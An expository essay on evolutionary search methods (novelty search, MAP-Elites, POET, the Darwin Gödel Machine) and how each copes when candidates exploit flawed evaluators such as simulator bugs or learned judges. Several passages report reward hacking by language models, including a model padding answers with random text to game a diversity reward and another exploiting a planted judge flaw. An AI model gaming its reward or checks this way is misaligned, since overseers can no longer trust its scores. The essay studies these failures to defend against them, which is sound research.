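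*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) examined searches in which language models write the new candidates. Models that produced more novel candidates did not get better final results. How often a model improved on the best score so far was a much better predictor. The study measured novelty but did not select for it, so it does not test novelty search itself. It suggests that a search can produce many unfamiliar candidates without making progress.

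### Why escaping deception does not stop exploits

In the maze and walking experiments, the intended solution scored higher than the dead ends, and the descriptor separated the two. This is the most favourable of the four cases in the first section. Novelty search reached the intended solution, as its designers hoped, and the solution could then be identified by its higher score.

That final check may not catch an exploit. Suppose a bug in the maze simulator lets a robot pass through walls. A robot that drives straight through them and finishes within five units of the goal would count as a solution, and the search would stop and report a success. Neither the descriptor nor the goal check can distinguish this robot from one that followed the corridors, because both finish in the same position.

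Novelty search might even find such a bug sooner, because passing through walls opens up new places. In the case of the sliding robot, suppose walkers can finish anywhere within ten metres of the start, and sliders anywhere within forty. The larger circle has sixteen times the area, so if the search covers it evenly, about 94% of the recorded final positions will be ones that only sliders can reach. Nearly all the behaviour in the archive then comes from the same bug, even though no single slider has taken over.

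Real searches also favour whatever changes the descriptor most. When Gomes and colleagues described a swarm by the robots' distance from their common centre, more of the evolved behaviours used the arena's walls, because moving near them greatly affected novelty. When they described it by the number of robot groups instead, the behaviours involved following other robots and breaking up groups. The walls were part of the task, but the search would favour a bug in the same way if it had a comparable effect on the descriptor.

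Software testers hope to benefit from this tendency. *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty* (2024) added a novelty reward to Neatest, a program that evolves players to test games, in order to run more of each game's code, including parts that are hard to reach through ordinary play. Unexpected program states are useful to a tester, but engineers who use novelty search to evolve a walking robot may get a collection of simulator faults.

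Novelty search resists exploits that change only the score. In the story of the deleted target files, novelty search would have continued as before if the descriptor had come from each program's output. It would still have needed another way to recognise a correct repair, since every program had a perfect score. But many descriptors rely on the same measurements as the evaluator. Lehman and Stanley calculated both fitness and novelty from the robot's position, so an error in that position would corrupt both.

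The problem is worse when the exploit and the intended solution have the same descriptor. Liu and colleagues note that candidates with identical descriptors may perform very differently, and that novelty cannot distinguish between them. The order in which they appear also matters. Suppose three robots slide ten metres by gently vibrating their feet before any robot has learned to walk. In the worked example, these three sliders would reduce the ten-metre walker's novelty from 8 to zero, so selection would work against the first real walker.

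If the descriptor does separate them, someone still has to find the walker among the recorded behaviours. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) describes a practical method that runs novelty search without a fitness function, clusters the recorded behaviours and shows the user the results. The user can then pick out the walker even if its score is low. However, the clustering uses the same representation as the search, so the user may never see a walker whose representation is too similar to a slider's.

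An archive can also help after the engineers repair the simulator. If it stores complete genomes, not only descriptors, they can retest all the old candidates. A walker recorded before the sliders spread could then become the best candidate, even if its lineage had died out. Lehman and Stanley found that the search did not need a complete archive to solve the hard maze, since it succeeded in all 40 runs when they kept only the latest 250 entries. But a limited archive overwrites its oldest entries first, so it might lose the early walker before anyone discovers the bug.

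### Minimal criteria

In the open maze, most of the new behaviour had nothing to do with the task. Minimal criteria novelty search is designed to rule out such behaviour by requiring candidates to meet a basic standard before they can breed. Among those that qualify, selection still favours novelty. In the open maze, requiring robots to stay inside would have much the same effect as putting the walls back. Lehman and Stanley compare the method to nature, where organisms live in very different ways but must all reproduce for their lineages to continue.

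Gomes and colleagues report that when Lehman and Stanley tested the method on two maze tasks in 2010, it found solutions more consistently than novelty search or fitness-based search. They also list its drawbacks. Choosing a suitable criterion takes knowledge of the task. If no candidate meets the criterion, the search is effectively random, so the designers may first have to evolve one that does. If the criterion is too strict, most mutations break it and the search wastes many evaluations.

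An exploit that meets the criterion can make the loss of diversity worse. Suppose a robot must travel at least five metres to breed. None of the falling robots qualifies, and neither does the half-formed walker that manages one metre. When the first slider reaches five metres, it is the only robot allowed to breed, so if the algorithm replaces the whole population at once, every robot in the next generation descends from it. Ordinary tournaments would take longer to fill the population with one robot's descendants. Novelty search would create variety among the slider's descendants, but the earlier lineages would be gone.

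The outcome is better if a walker already exists. It covers ten metres, so it and the slider both qualify and then compete only on novelty, with no extra credit for the slider's higher score. Designers who know about the bug can also write a criterion that excludes the slider, for example by requiring every foot to stay above the floor.

Gomes and colleagues developed a version in which the criterion is a minimum fitness that gradually rises, so the search can begin with poor candidates and concentrate on better ones later. In their tests, this version outperformed several other algorithms and kept behaviour diverse. With the floor bug, though, the rising minimum would eventually favour the slider, because even the best possible walker can no longer breed once the minimum passes ten metres.

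## Quality-diversity search: keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search stops rewarding a good walker once its behaviour is familiar. Quality-diversity methods keep the highest-scoring candidate of each kind of behaviour and let it breed until another of the same kind scores higher. A candidate that slides forty metres can therefore replace one that walks ten only if the method classes sliding and walking as the same kind of behaviour.

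### MAP-Elites and local competition

The most popular quality-diversity method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The designers choose a fitness measure and a behaviour descriptor with a few features, such as a robot's height and weight. They divide each feature into ranges, which turns the descriptor into a grid of cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

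1. Create some random candidates, evaluate them, and keep the best one in each cell. This candidate is the cell's elite.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, with equal chances for all of them, and mutate a copy of its elite.
3. Evaluate the offspring, and use its descriptor to find its cell.
4. If that cell is empty, or the offspring scores higher than the elite there, the offspring takes the cell. Otherwise, discard the offspring.
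5. Return to step 2 until the computing budget runs out.

An offspring can land in a different cell from its parent, so a mutated copy of the best tall robot may become the best short one.

Here, an exploit competes only with the elite in its own cell, and a high score doesn't make it a parent more often. In an archive of a thousand filled cells, a slider that holds one cell produces about one in every thousand offspring, even if its score is billions of metres.

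Lehman and Stanley had already published a related method, novelty search with local competition, in 2011. It gives each candidate a novelty score and a local score. The local score is the share of the candidate's nearest neighbours in behaviour that have lower fitness. Multi-objective selection then uses both scores. If a walker travels ten metres and all twenty of its nearest neighbours travel less, its local score is 100%, which no slider can exceed. If the descriptor can't separate walkers from sliders, and fifteen of the twenty neighbours are sliders that travel farther, the walker's local score is at most 25%.

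Mouret and Clune point out that the search scores candidates against their neighbours but then has them compete on those scores with the whole population. This makes it hard to predict where the search will concentrate. Early in a run, when there are few candidates to compare, even the nearest neighbours may behave very differently. An older method by Clune and colleagues combined diversity with fitness across the whole population. According to Mouret and Clune, a few high performers dominate such a search, and it may discard the best candidate yet found in a lower-scoring region. For example, it might discard the best walker so far because the population is full of higher-scoring sliders.

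### One exploit on a six-cell grid

Suppose the engineers sort robots by body height and by how much of the run their feet spend on the ground. The table shows the elite's score in each cell before any exploit appears and after each of two exploits has spread as far as it can.

| Kind of robot | No exploit | Slide | Knee glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, feet down less than a third of the time | 1 m | 1 m | 10^9 m |
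| Low, a third to two-thirds | 10 m (best walker) | 10 m | 10^9 m |
| Low, more than two-thirds | 3 m | 40 m | 10^9 m |
| Tall, less than a third | 2 m (falls over) | 2 m | 10^9 m |
| Tall, a third to two-thirds | 6 m | 6 m | 10^9 m |
| Tall, more than two-thirds | 1 m | 1 m | 10^9 m |
| **Cells filled** | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| **Sum of scores** | 23 m | 60 m | 6 × 10^9 m |

**An exploit with its own behaviour.** The slide works only for a low robot that keeps its feet on the floor, so the sliding robot takes only one cell, replacing a robot that shuffled three metres. The walker keeps its cell and breeds as often as before. As with niching, the engineers can find the walker if they watch the best robot of each kind.

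Mouret and Clune found something similar when they evolved soft robots made of small cubes. Their map had a narrow column of high scores where robots filled about 7% of the available space. These robots were vertical sheets one cube thick, and a quirk of the simulator let them move faster than thicker robots. The sheets filled only that column, and other designs filled the rest of the map.

Some exploits work with any behaviour. Suppose the simulator reports a billion metres whenever a robot bends a knee past its limit in the last tenth of a second of a run. This barely changes how long the feet are on the ground, so robots of every kind can use it. A robot that uses the glitch replaces the elite in any cell it lands in, unless that elite uses it too. The robot that takes the walker's cell may only hop on the spot, provided its feet are on the ground for the right share of the time.

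If offspring always inherit the glitch and are equally likely to land in any of M cells, the expected number of offspring until it fills the grid is

2M × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1))

This is about 27 offspring for six cells and 15,000 for a thousand, exactly twice Rudolph's result for a population of the same size in which the better of two random candidates overwrites the worse. In practice offspring tend to land near their parents' cells. This slows the spread, much as it does when candidates compete only with their neighbours on a grid, but MAP-Elites offers no lasting protection against this exploit.

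**An exploit in the same cell as the intended solution.** Now suppose the engineers sort robots only by compass direction. The ten-metre walker holds the northbound cell until a slider travels forty metres north, and then the algorithm discards the walker. Walkers that head east, south or west last until a slider goes the same way. If the exploit scores lower than a finished walker, the walker wins the cell. If they tie, the first to arrive keeps it.

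### Full archives with little variety

Researchers often judge an archive by its coverage (the number or share of cells that contain a candidate) and its QD-score (the sum of the elites' scores). Neither measure reveals the knee glitch, because coverage stays at six cells out of six and the QD-score rises from 23 metres to six billion.

A harmless version of this appears in *Evolutionary Level Repair* (2025), which repaired computer-game levels. MAP-Elites sorted the repaired levels by their ropes and ladders and filled 68% of the cells. Yet most of the repairs added extra ladders, which let the player move in all four directions, so players crossed the levels in similar ways. Adding ladders is a legitimate repair, but the coverage figure doesn't show that most of the archive relies on the same trick.

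An archive that has no fixed grid can also grow without becoming more varied. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, a language model decides whether each new entry differs enough from its nearest neighbours. The archive grew throughout the runs, but the average difference in meaning between entries changed little after about 100 evaluations. According to the paper, later entries probably filled gaps in a region the archive already spanned.

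Elites may be closely related even when their behaviour varies. Mouret and Clune picked four elites at random from a finished map of neural networks and found that all four descended from the same random network. Four elites are too few to show that the whole map shares that ancestor, but one candidate's descendants can evidently reach distant parts of an archive as their behaviour diverges. If the shared ancestor carries an exploit that works with any behaviour, its descendants can take that exploit into every region they reach.

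### Does keeping many elites help find the best one?

Most offspring in MAP-Elites come from elites with mediocre scores, which seems wasteful if the goal is a single good solution. Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with other methods on several tasks. In one, small neural networks had to decide whether both halves of an eight-pixel pattern contained an object. The map had 512 × 512 cells, based on the networks' connection cost and modularity. Each method had twenty runs and the same number of evaluations.

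MAP-Elites found better single networks than ordinary fitness-based evolution, novelty search with local competition or random sampling. It also filled more cells, and with better networks. Ordinary evolution searched only for the best network, so its worse result suggests that the task was deceptive.

On the soft robots, MAP-Elites again covered far more of the map. Its best robot was not significantly better than the best from ordinary evolution or from a search that rewarded both fitness and diversity. Within the cells each method filled, the MAP-Elites robots also fell further short of the best known robots for those cells, probably because the search had spread its evaluations over many more cells. Only 20 of the 30 planned runs had finished. Mouret and Clune called the paper a preliminary draft and said they would redo all the experiments.

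Mathematical proofs give firmer evidence for some problems. Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, compared MAP-Elites with a plain algorithm with the same population size and mutation. In the plain algorithm, an offspring replaces the worst member of the whole population if it scores higher than that member.

One of their problems includes tasks such as placing k sensors to cover as much area as possible. Additional sensors give diminishing returns because their areas overlap. The descriptor is the number of sensors, so the archive keeps the best arrangement found with one sensor, with two, and so on. From any arrangement, some additional sensor closes at least 1/k of the gap to the best possible coverage. If the cell for j sensors has reached a share c(j) of that optimum, one suitable mutation can therefore give

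c(j + 1) ≥ c(j) + (1 − c(j))/k

After k such steps, the share is at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, which is 65% for ten sensors and never less than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. MAP-Elites reaches this share in expected polynomial time. On some instances, the plain algorithm needs exponential time to reach about half of the optimum. The archive keeps small arrangements that later ones can build on, whereas the plain algorithm may delete them because larger ones score higher.

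The gap is wider for set cover, where the task is to cover m elements at the lowest cost. MAP-Elites finds a solution costing at most ln m + 1 times the minimum in expected polynomial time. On some instances, the plain algorithm needs exponential time to find one costing less than 2^(m+1)/m times the minimum. With twenty elements, these factors are about 4 and 105,000.

Bossek and Sudholt had obtained related results in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023). One is that MAP-Elites finds the lowest-weight set of links joining all the points in a network in expected polynomial time, if the descriptor counts the separate pieces still to be joined. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (2024) extends the approach to shortest paths, with one cell for each pair of points.

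In all these proofs, the fitness function measures the real goal and the descriptor marks progress toward it. The proofs support using quality diversity against deception, but they don't apply to an exploit that outscores the intended solution, because a higher score is then no longer progress.

### Repertoires for damaged robots

An archive can be useful even when the scores in it are wrong. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. The descriptor recorded the proportion of time each foot touched the ground, rounded to one of five values, giving 5^6 = 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated evaluations, which took about two weeks, the archive held roughly 13,000 gaits.

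The researchers then damaged the real robot, for example by removing a leg. The simulated speeds no longer applied, so the robot tested promising gaits and corrected its predictions for similar ones. If measurement noise is negligible, the prediction for gait x after one test of gait a is

predicted(x) = simulated(x) + s(x, a) × (measured(a) − simulated(a))

Here s is the similarity between the two gaits' descriptors, from 0 for unrelated gaits to 1 for identical ones. The robot stops testing when a gait achieves at least 90% of the best remaining prediction.

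Across four kinds of damage, the robot's typical speed after adapting was 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for a standard hand-designed gait. Adapting took about a minute and eight trials. The undamaged robot also walked faster with an evolved gait (0.32 metres per second) than with the standard one (0.24).

The same procedure could uncover a simulator exploit, since the real robot acts as a second evaluator. Suppose the slider covers forty metres in simulation and one metre in reality. Its predicted distance falls by 39 metres, and the predictions for gaits with a similarity of 0.5 to it fall by 19.5 metres. A walker with a very different descriptor keeps its prediction of ten metres and may be tested next. A walker with a descriptor close to the slider's would lose most or all of its predicted distance and might be tested much later. If gaits that exploit the knee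 glitch have filled the archive, it may contain no walkers to test.

Lehman and colleagues recount that the researchers thought no robot could walk with all six feet off the ground for the whole run, but MAP-Elites found one that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Whether or not this counts as an exploit, it occupied its own cell in the archive and did not replace the thousands of upright gaits in other cells.

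A search for a single solution can end with a gait like this. *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (2020) compared MAP-Elites with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that improves one controller, on a simulated six-legged robot. Proximal policy optimisation quite often settled on flipping the robot over and walking upside down. Its median distance was 1.5 metres, against 3 metres for MAP-Elites. Walking upside down was a dead end that scored lower than other gaits, so this is further evidence about deception.

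### Choosing a descriptor

Cully and colleagues got qualitatively similar results with other descriptors, even when they drew six features at random from a list of 63. The choice of descriptor matters more in deceptive mazes, where Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015), in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, found that performance depends on how well the descriptor aligns with fitness, meaning the extent to which new behaviour tends to bring higher scores. Pugh, Soros and Stanley followed up in *Quality Diversity* (2016) by testing 15 versions of the algorithms on three mazes, with 20 runs of each combination.

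As in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, fitness was straight-line closeness to the goal, which favoured some dead ends. One descriptor was the robot's final position, which is well aligned with reaching the goal because a robot that keeps reaching new places eventually gets there. The other was the compass direction the robot mostly faced in each fifth of its run. This gives 4^5, or 1,024, combinations, and a robot can produce all of them without leaving a dead end.

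In the two harder mazes, every search that used only the direction descriptor made less progress than ordinary fitness-based search. In the hardest maze, only one of these searches found any solutions, and it found two in twenty runs. Every search that used the final position, alone or with direction, did better than fitness-based search.

In the easiest maze, most runs of MAP-Elites with the direction descriptor had QD-scores between 950,000 and 1,000,000, out of a possible 1,024,000. Three runs scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 although all their cells were full, because many cells contained robots that drove around inside the main dead end. The researchers could see this because they had scored the finished archives by the shortest route a robot could drive, a measure the search never used. The straight-line score would have made the dead ends look better than they were.

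Feiden and Garcke (2023), in *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, also found that the QD-score poorly predicts whether a version of MAP-Elites will solve a maze.

Designers often want variety in a feature that is poorly aligned with fitness. Pugh, Soros and Stanley recommend using that feature together with an aligned one. Their method that combined novelty in final position with novelty and local competition in direction had one of the best QD-scores in each of the three mazes. To check whether a feature is aligned, they suggest testing whether novelty search on that feature alone beats fitness-based search.

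This advice assumes that a high score means success. If sliders score highest, a well-aligned descriptor leads the search toward sliding. To protect the intended solution, a descriptor has to separate it from the exploit, which is hard to arrange before the exploit is known. Some descriptors are unlikely to help at all. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves document-retrieval programs, sorts them by code length and by how much their text differs from that of other programs, but a program that cheats can have any code length.

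Another possible safeguard is to keep a spare candidate in each cell. Pugh, Soros and Stanley tested a version of MAP-Elites in which a new candidate that scores below the elite has a 30% chance of taking a second place in the cell. With the final-position descriptor, this version made more progress than standard MAP-Elites in both harder mazes. A walker could survive in the second place after a slider had taken its cell, but each later candidate that failed to beat the slider would have a 30% chance of replacing the walker, so on average the walker would be gone after about three such candidates.

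### Lucky elites in noisy evaluations

If a robot's score varies between runs, it may become its cell's elite by luck. MAP-Elites never re-evaluates elites, so one unusually good run can keep a mediocre robot in its cell for the rest of the search.

Suppose a hundred equally good robots land in one cell. Each truly averages ten metres, with a standard deviation of two metres between runs. The highest of the hundred scores will be about fifteen metres. A robot that truly averages twelve metres then has only about a 7% chance of beating the elite's score in one evaluation.

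Noise also affects the descriptor. A robot that stumbles once may end up in a cell where it doesn't normally belong. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the result an illusory archive. To correct it, the researchers evaluate every stored candidate several more times, place it by its average descriptor and keep the candidate with the best estimated score in each cell. Some cells may end up empty, and others may get a different elite. This shows more accurately what the archive contains, but it can't bring back good candidates that the search discarded.

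The simplest way to prevent this is to evaluate every offspring several times. Averaging sixteen runs per robot reduces the standard deviation of its score from two metres to half a metre. The luckiest of the hundred robots then scores about 11.3 metres, and the better robot beats it about 93% of the time. But the search needs sixteen times as many evaluations.

*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) proposes Archive-sampling, a method that takes less compute because it uses the extra evaluations on candidates already in the archive. It repeatedly empties the archive, evaluates each stored candidate once more and puts it back according to its average score and descriptor so far. Each cell holds several candidates, so it doesn't become empty when its elite moves to another cell, and a candidate that scored low by bad luck can stay and be evaluated again.

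These methods recover candidates that are better than the lucky ones, but they can't detect an exploit that works every time. The slider covers forty metres in every test, so it keeps its lead after averaging. Even an unreliable exploit can have the best average score, as the Q\*bert bug did. The extra places in each cell don't protect a walker for long, since a few sliders can fill them all.

### When the evaluator is a learned model

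An evaluator trained on examples may have flaws that affect cells throughout the archive. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used MAP-Elites to evolve images for a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. Each class had its own cell, where an image's score was the network's confidence that the image belonged to that class.

When the genome described regular patterns, the median confidence across classes reached 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to that for natural photographs. People could not recognise most of the images, although the images often contained a feature typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. When the genome set each pixel separately, the median was only 22% after 20,000 generations, but the network still placed images in 45 classes with at least 99% confidence.

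The archive was full and its images looked very different from one another, but most of them exploited the same evaluator. The pattern-based genome could produce recognisable images, and visitors to a website had already evolved some by choosing the ones they liked, but the network's scores gave such images little advantage in the search. The researchers also added the fooling images to the training data of a network that classifies handwritten digits and trained it to reject them. Evolution still found new images that fooled the network, even after many rounds of retraining.

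Language models can rate qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether a story is any good. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) used them to write short texts, score their quality and sort them by features such as genre or sentiment. Two people then rated each text in a sample of 140. Their ratings rose with the model's scores over most of the range, but not between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect that the search had found phrasings that the model rated more highly than human readers did. MAP-Elites keeps the highest scorer in each cell, so it tends to fill the archive with texts from this unreliable range.

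The method clearly beat all the alternatives on the judge's scores, including repeated sampling from a fixed prompt without any search. When humans rated the texts, the method and the fixed prompt were almost level on a combined measure of quality and diversity (0.772 against 0.767), and the fixed prompt's texts had a higher average quality (4.1 out of 5 against 3.9).

The starting texts mattered more. Human raters gave an average quality rating of 3.9 to searches that began with hand-written examples and 2.2 to those that began with texts the model wrote from scratch, although the judge's QD-scores didn't clearly separate the two. The weak texts appeared in different cells, as they would if one flaw in the judge affected all kinds of text.

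A simpler judge, which converted each text to a list of numbers and scored how closely it matched the list for a task description, did worse. The highest-scoring texts became near-copies of the description, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". In four matched comparisons, human ratings averaged 1.9 with this judge and 3.2 with the language model as judge.

The researchers suggest using several judges, in the hope that they have different blind spots. Nguyen and colleagues found mixed support for this. Some of their images fooled two separately trained networks with at least 99.99% confidence, while others fooled only the network they had evolved against. Trusting a judge because it agrees with people on a small sample is also risky. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories the developers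 used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories.

A search can also exploit the measure of diversity. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems and rewarded it for correct and varied answers. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text, which made its responses look diverse. When the researchers tried counting diversity only for responses related to the question, the model added random text that was superficially related. Candidates in an archive could spread to new cells in the same way if irrelevant text changed their descriptors.

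It helps to keep a separate test that the search cannot optimise against. *DEI* (2026) uses MAP-Elites with language models to evolve programs for Core War. It determines each program's fitness using opponents that change during the search, but measures final quality against a fixed, held-out set of human-written programs.

Engineers can also use quality diversity to look for exploits before relying on an evaluator. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) does this for models that score individual reasoning steps. Its grid has 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five sizes, and the search keeps the edit in each cell that most inflates the score. These edits become training examples for repairing the reward model. The paper warns that full coverage of the grid gives no information about exploits that use other kinds of edit.

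### Experiments with a planted exploit

None of these quality-diversity experiments planted a known exploit and measured whether the search recovered the intended solution. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) did plant a flaw, in a reinforcement learning experiment whose judge accepted every answer written without the usual box around it. The model began to exploit the flaw at training step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. The experiment measured when exploitation began in a single model, so it had no population in which a better solution could survive.

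The mazes of Pugh, Soros and Stanley come closest to a test of recovery. The researchers built in the dead ends and could score every stored robot by its true distance from the goal. However, a robot that solved the maze always scored higher than one in a dead end. The researchers could add a wall that robots can drive through because of a simulator bug, and compare how often MAP-Elites keeps a robot that follows the corridors with and without the bug. They could then repair the wall and score the archive again. The direction descriptor might separate robots that follow the corridors from those that drive through the wall, which final position cannot do.

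## Open-ended search: when the task or the competitors also change

A robot that slides forty metres scores forty whether it is the only slider or one of a thousand. MAP-Elites can confine it to one cell, but its lead over a robot that walks ten metres stays the same. In some other searches, an exploit's lead shrinks because a candidate's success depends on which others are present, or because the task keeps changing. Many of these searches aim to be open-ended, meaning that they keep producing new forms indefinitely instead of stopping at a goal.

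### A parasite that needs its hosts

An advantage is frequency-dependent if it changes as the candidates that have it become more common. Fitness sharing and novelty search create this effect with a formula. In Tierra, an artificial world that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, the effect arose from how the inhabitants interacted.

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes a population of short programs that share one block of computer memory and take turns using the processor. No evaluator scores them. A program leaves descendants by copying itself, and once the memory is 80% full, the system removes programs from the head of a queue. Old programs and those whose instructions often fail tend to be near the head. Ray wrote the first program, 80 instructions long, only to copy itself. Random errors introduce variation. Programs can't overwrite one another, but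 they can read and run one another's code.

The first parasite can arise when one flipped bit turns the marker at the start of the copying procedure into the marker for the end of the program. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those, so its offspring has no copying procedure. When the offspring calls the procedure, the system searches nearby memory for the right marker, finds it in a neighbour and runs the neighbour's code. The parasite has only about half as much to copy as its host, so it can reproduce almost twice as fast, as Ray notes in *parasites* (1996).

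A simplified calculation shows why such a parasite can't replace its hosts entirely. Suppose a parasite copies itself 80/45, or 1.78, times as fast as a host if at least one of the six programs within its reach is a host, and can't copy itself otherwise. If parasites make up a share p of the population and live at random positions, then on average

parasite's speed relative to a host = 1.78 × (1 − p^6)

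| Share of the population with the exploit | Parasite's speed relative to a host | Slider's score relative to a walker |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.78 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 4 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 4 |

Parasites and hosts reproduce equally fast when 87% of the population are parasites. Above that share, hosts reproduce faster. In Tierra itself, the shares kept changing. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' calls failed, the errors moved the parasites up the removal queue, and they died. The hosts then recovered and the cycle began again.

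The parasite also preserved variety among the hosts. Ray switched off mutation and started a community with hosts of 20 different sizes, under conditions that favoured small programs. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes were left. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 15 host sizes survived alongside the parasite. Ray likened the parasite to a keystone species in ecology, whose presence keeps many others from dying out. He reports only one such comparison, so some of the difference may be chance.

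Further evolution could undo the effect. Some hosts became immune, and one later parasite evolved a way around this. Hyper-parasites then appeared, which take control of any parasite that runs their copying code and make it copy them instead. They drove the parasites to extinction and left a community that Ray describes as relatively uniform genetically. A hyper-parasite can also copy itself without help, so its numbers did not fall when the parasites disappeared. Sliding robots can likewise persist without walkers, unlike the ordinary parasites, which depended on their hosts and so did not eliminate them.

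A program's advantage can also grow as it becomes more common. The hyper-parasites gave rise to programs of 61 instructions that could copy themselves only next to similar programs. Programs of 27 instructions later invaded these groups by occupying the space between two members and capturing the processor as it passed from one to the other.

Outside artificial life, an exploit can depend on other candidates in the same way if they compete directly. The five-in-a-row player from the 1997 class won by making distant moves that caused its opponents to run out of memory. If the programs that crashed had died out, those moves would have wasted its turns.

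### POET: tasks that evolve with their solvers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, made the tasks evolve as well. Their tasks are flat, two-dimensional obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot. A few numbers set the width of the gaps, the height of the stumps and steps, and the roughness of the ground. Each course has its own robot, controlled by a neural network. POET starts with one course of level ground and repeats three operations:

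1. It mutates courses whose robots score at least 200. A new course must pass a minimal criterion, which is that its robot scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial. Courses unlike the earlier ones get priority. POET keeps 20 at a time and drops the oldest.
2. It improves each robot on its own course, by trying 512 slightly altered copies of the network and moving the network toward the better ones.
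3. It tests the robots on one another's courses. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over that course.

A robot earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or using its motors heavily, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

The researchers took five difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and tried to solve each one directly with the same optimiser. They ran it five times per course, starting each run from a random network and allowing up to 16,000 steps.

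| Course | Best score in five direct runs | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 | 230 |
| Very rough ground | 39.6 | 230 |
| High stumps | 13.6 | 230 |
| Large downward steps | 24.0 | 230 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 | 230 |

The directly trained robots walked to an obstacle and stopped there. They kept their points by standing still until time ran out, whereas a clumsy jump would have lost them 100. The score was therefore deceptive, since a robot that crossed the obstacles would have earned far more.

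A gradual training plan did better. It began on level ground and raised the difficulty toward the target, using as many optimisation steps as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors. It often solved courses in the easiest of three difficulty classes but fell well short in the other two. When the researchers switched off transfers between courses, POET solved no course in the hardest class, which combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

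In one transfer, a change of task freed a robot from a dead end. The robot had learned to shuffle forward on its knees on level ground. A copy was moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, this standing robot was moved back to the level course and replaced the kneeling one. With equal training, the kneeling gait scored 309 points and the upright gait 349.

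These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because all the targets were courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues say POET can't guarantee a solution to a course that someone chooses in advance.

### A flaw that every environment shares

New courses can defeat an exploit that depends on the terrain. A robot that slides by vibrating its feet would probably stop at the first stump. The search would keep it for the level course, where it still outscores every walker, but would keep robots that step and jump for the other courses.

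POET's courses differed only in their obstacles. They all used the same physics simulator and scoring formula, so a flaw in either would be present in every course. For example, the knee glitch from the previous section gives a robot a billion metres however it moves. At the next round of transfers, POET would test the robot with the glitch on all the other courses, and it would win every one. The same transfers that rescue a kneeling robot would therefore spread the exploit to all 20 courses in one round.

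The search would then stop adding new tasks. The robot would score more than 300 points on any new course, so POET would reject every one as too easy. A glitch that earned a steady 250 points would be harder to notice, because new courses would keep meeting the criterion and the robots would seem to handle them. These outcomes are deduced from POET's rules, not observed in an experiment.

Wang and colleagues argue that a truly open-ended system must eventually change the reward function as well as the terrain. That could remove an exploit of the reward function, provided the new function doesn't share the flaw. But if every new function still rewards forward movement, the robot could still exploit a physics error that moves it forward.

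### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the candidates are coding agents, programs that let a language model read, write and run code. Each agent can edit its own program. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version replaces the proof with a test on a coding benchmark.

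The search begins with one simple agent, built on a language model that never changes. At each step, the search picks a parent from an archive. The parent uses the records of its failed tasks to propose a new feature, then adds it to a copy of its own code. The offspring enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The researchers ran 80 steps on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains repair tasks from real Python software, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. The researchers also tested versions with one part removed.

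| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the search made almost no progress because all later modifications built on one bad one. The advantage over always choosing the highest scorer is less certain, because the Polyglot figures come from 50 tasks and the gap is four tasks. (On the whole of Polyglot, the full system raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.) Still, the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents, which supports keeping weaker candidates.

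The archive keeps every working agent, so a high scorer can't make the other lineages extinct, but it can still crowd them out as parents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but never reaches zero. Suppose an exploit scores 100% and everything else scores 50%. The first agent with the exploit becomes a less likely parent with each working child, but a child that inherits the exploit starts with the same high score and no children of its own. The penalty for having offspring applies to each agent separately, so the family can keep growing.

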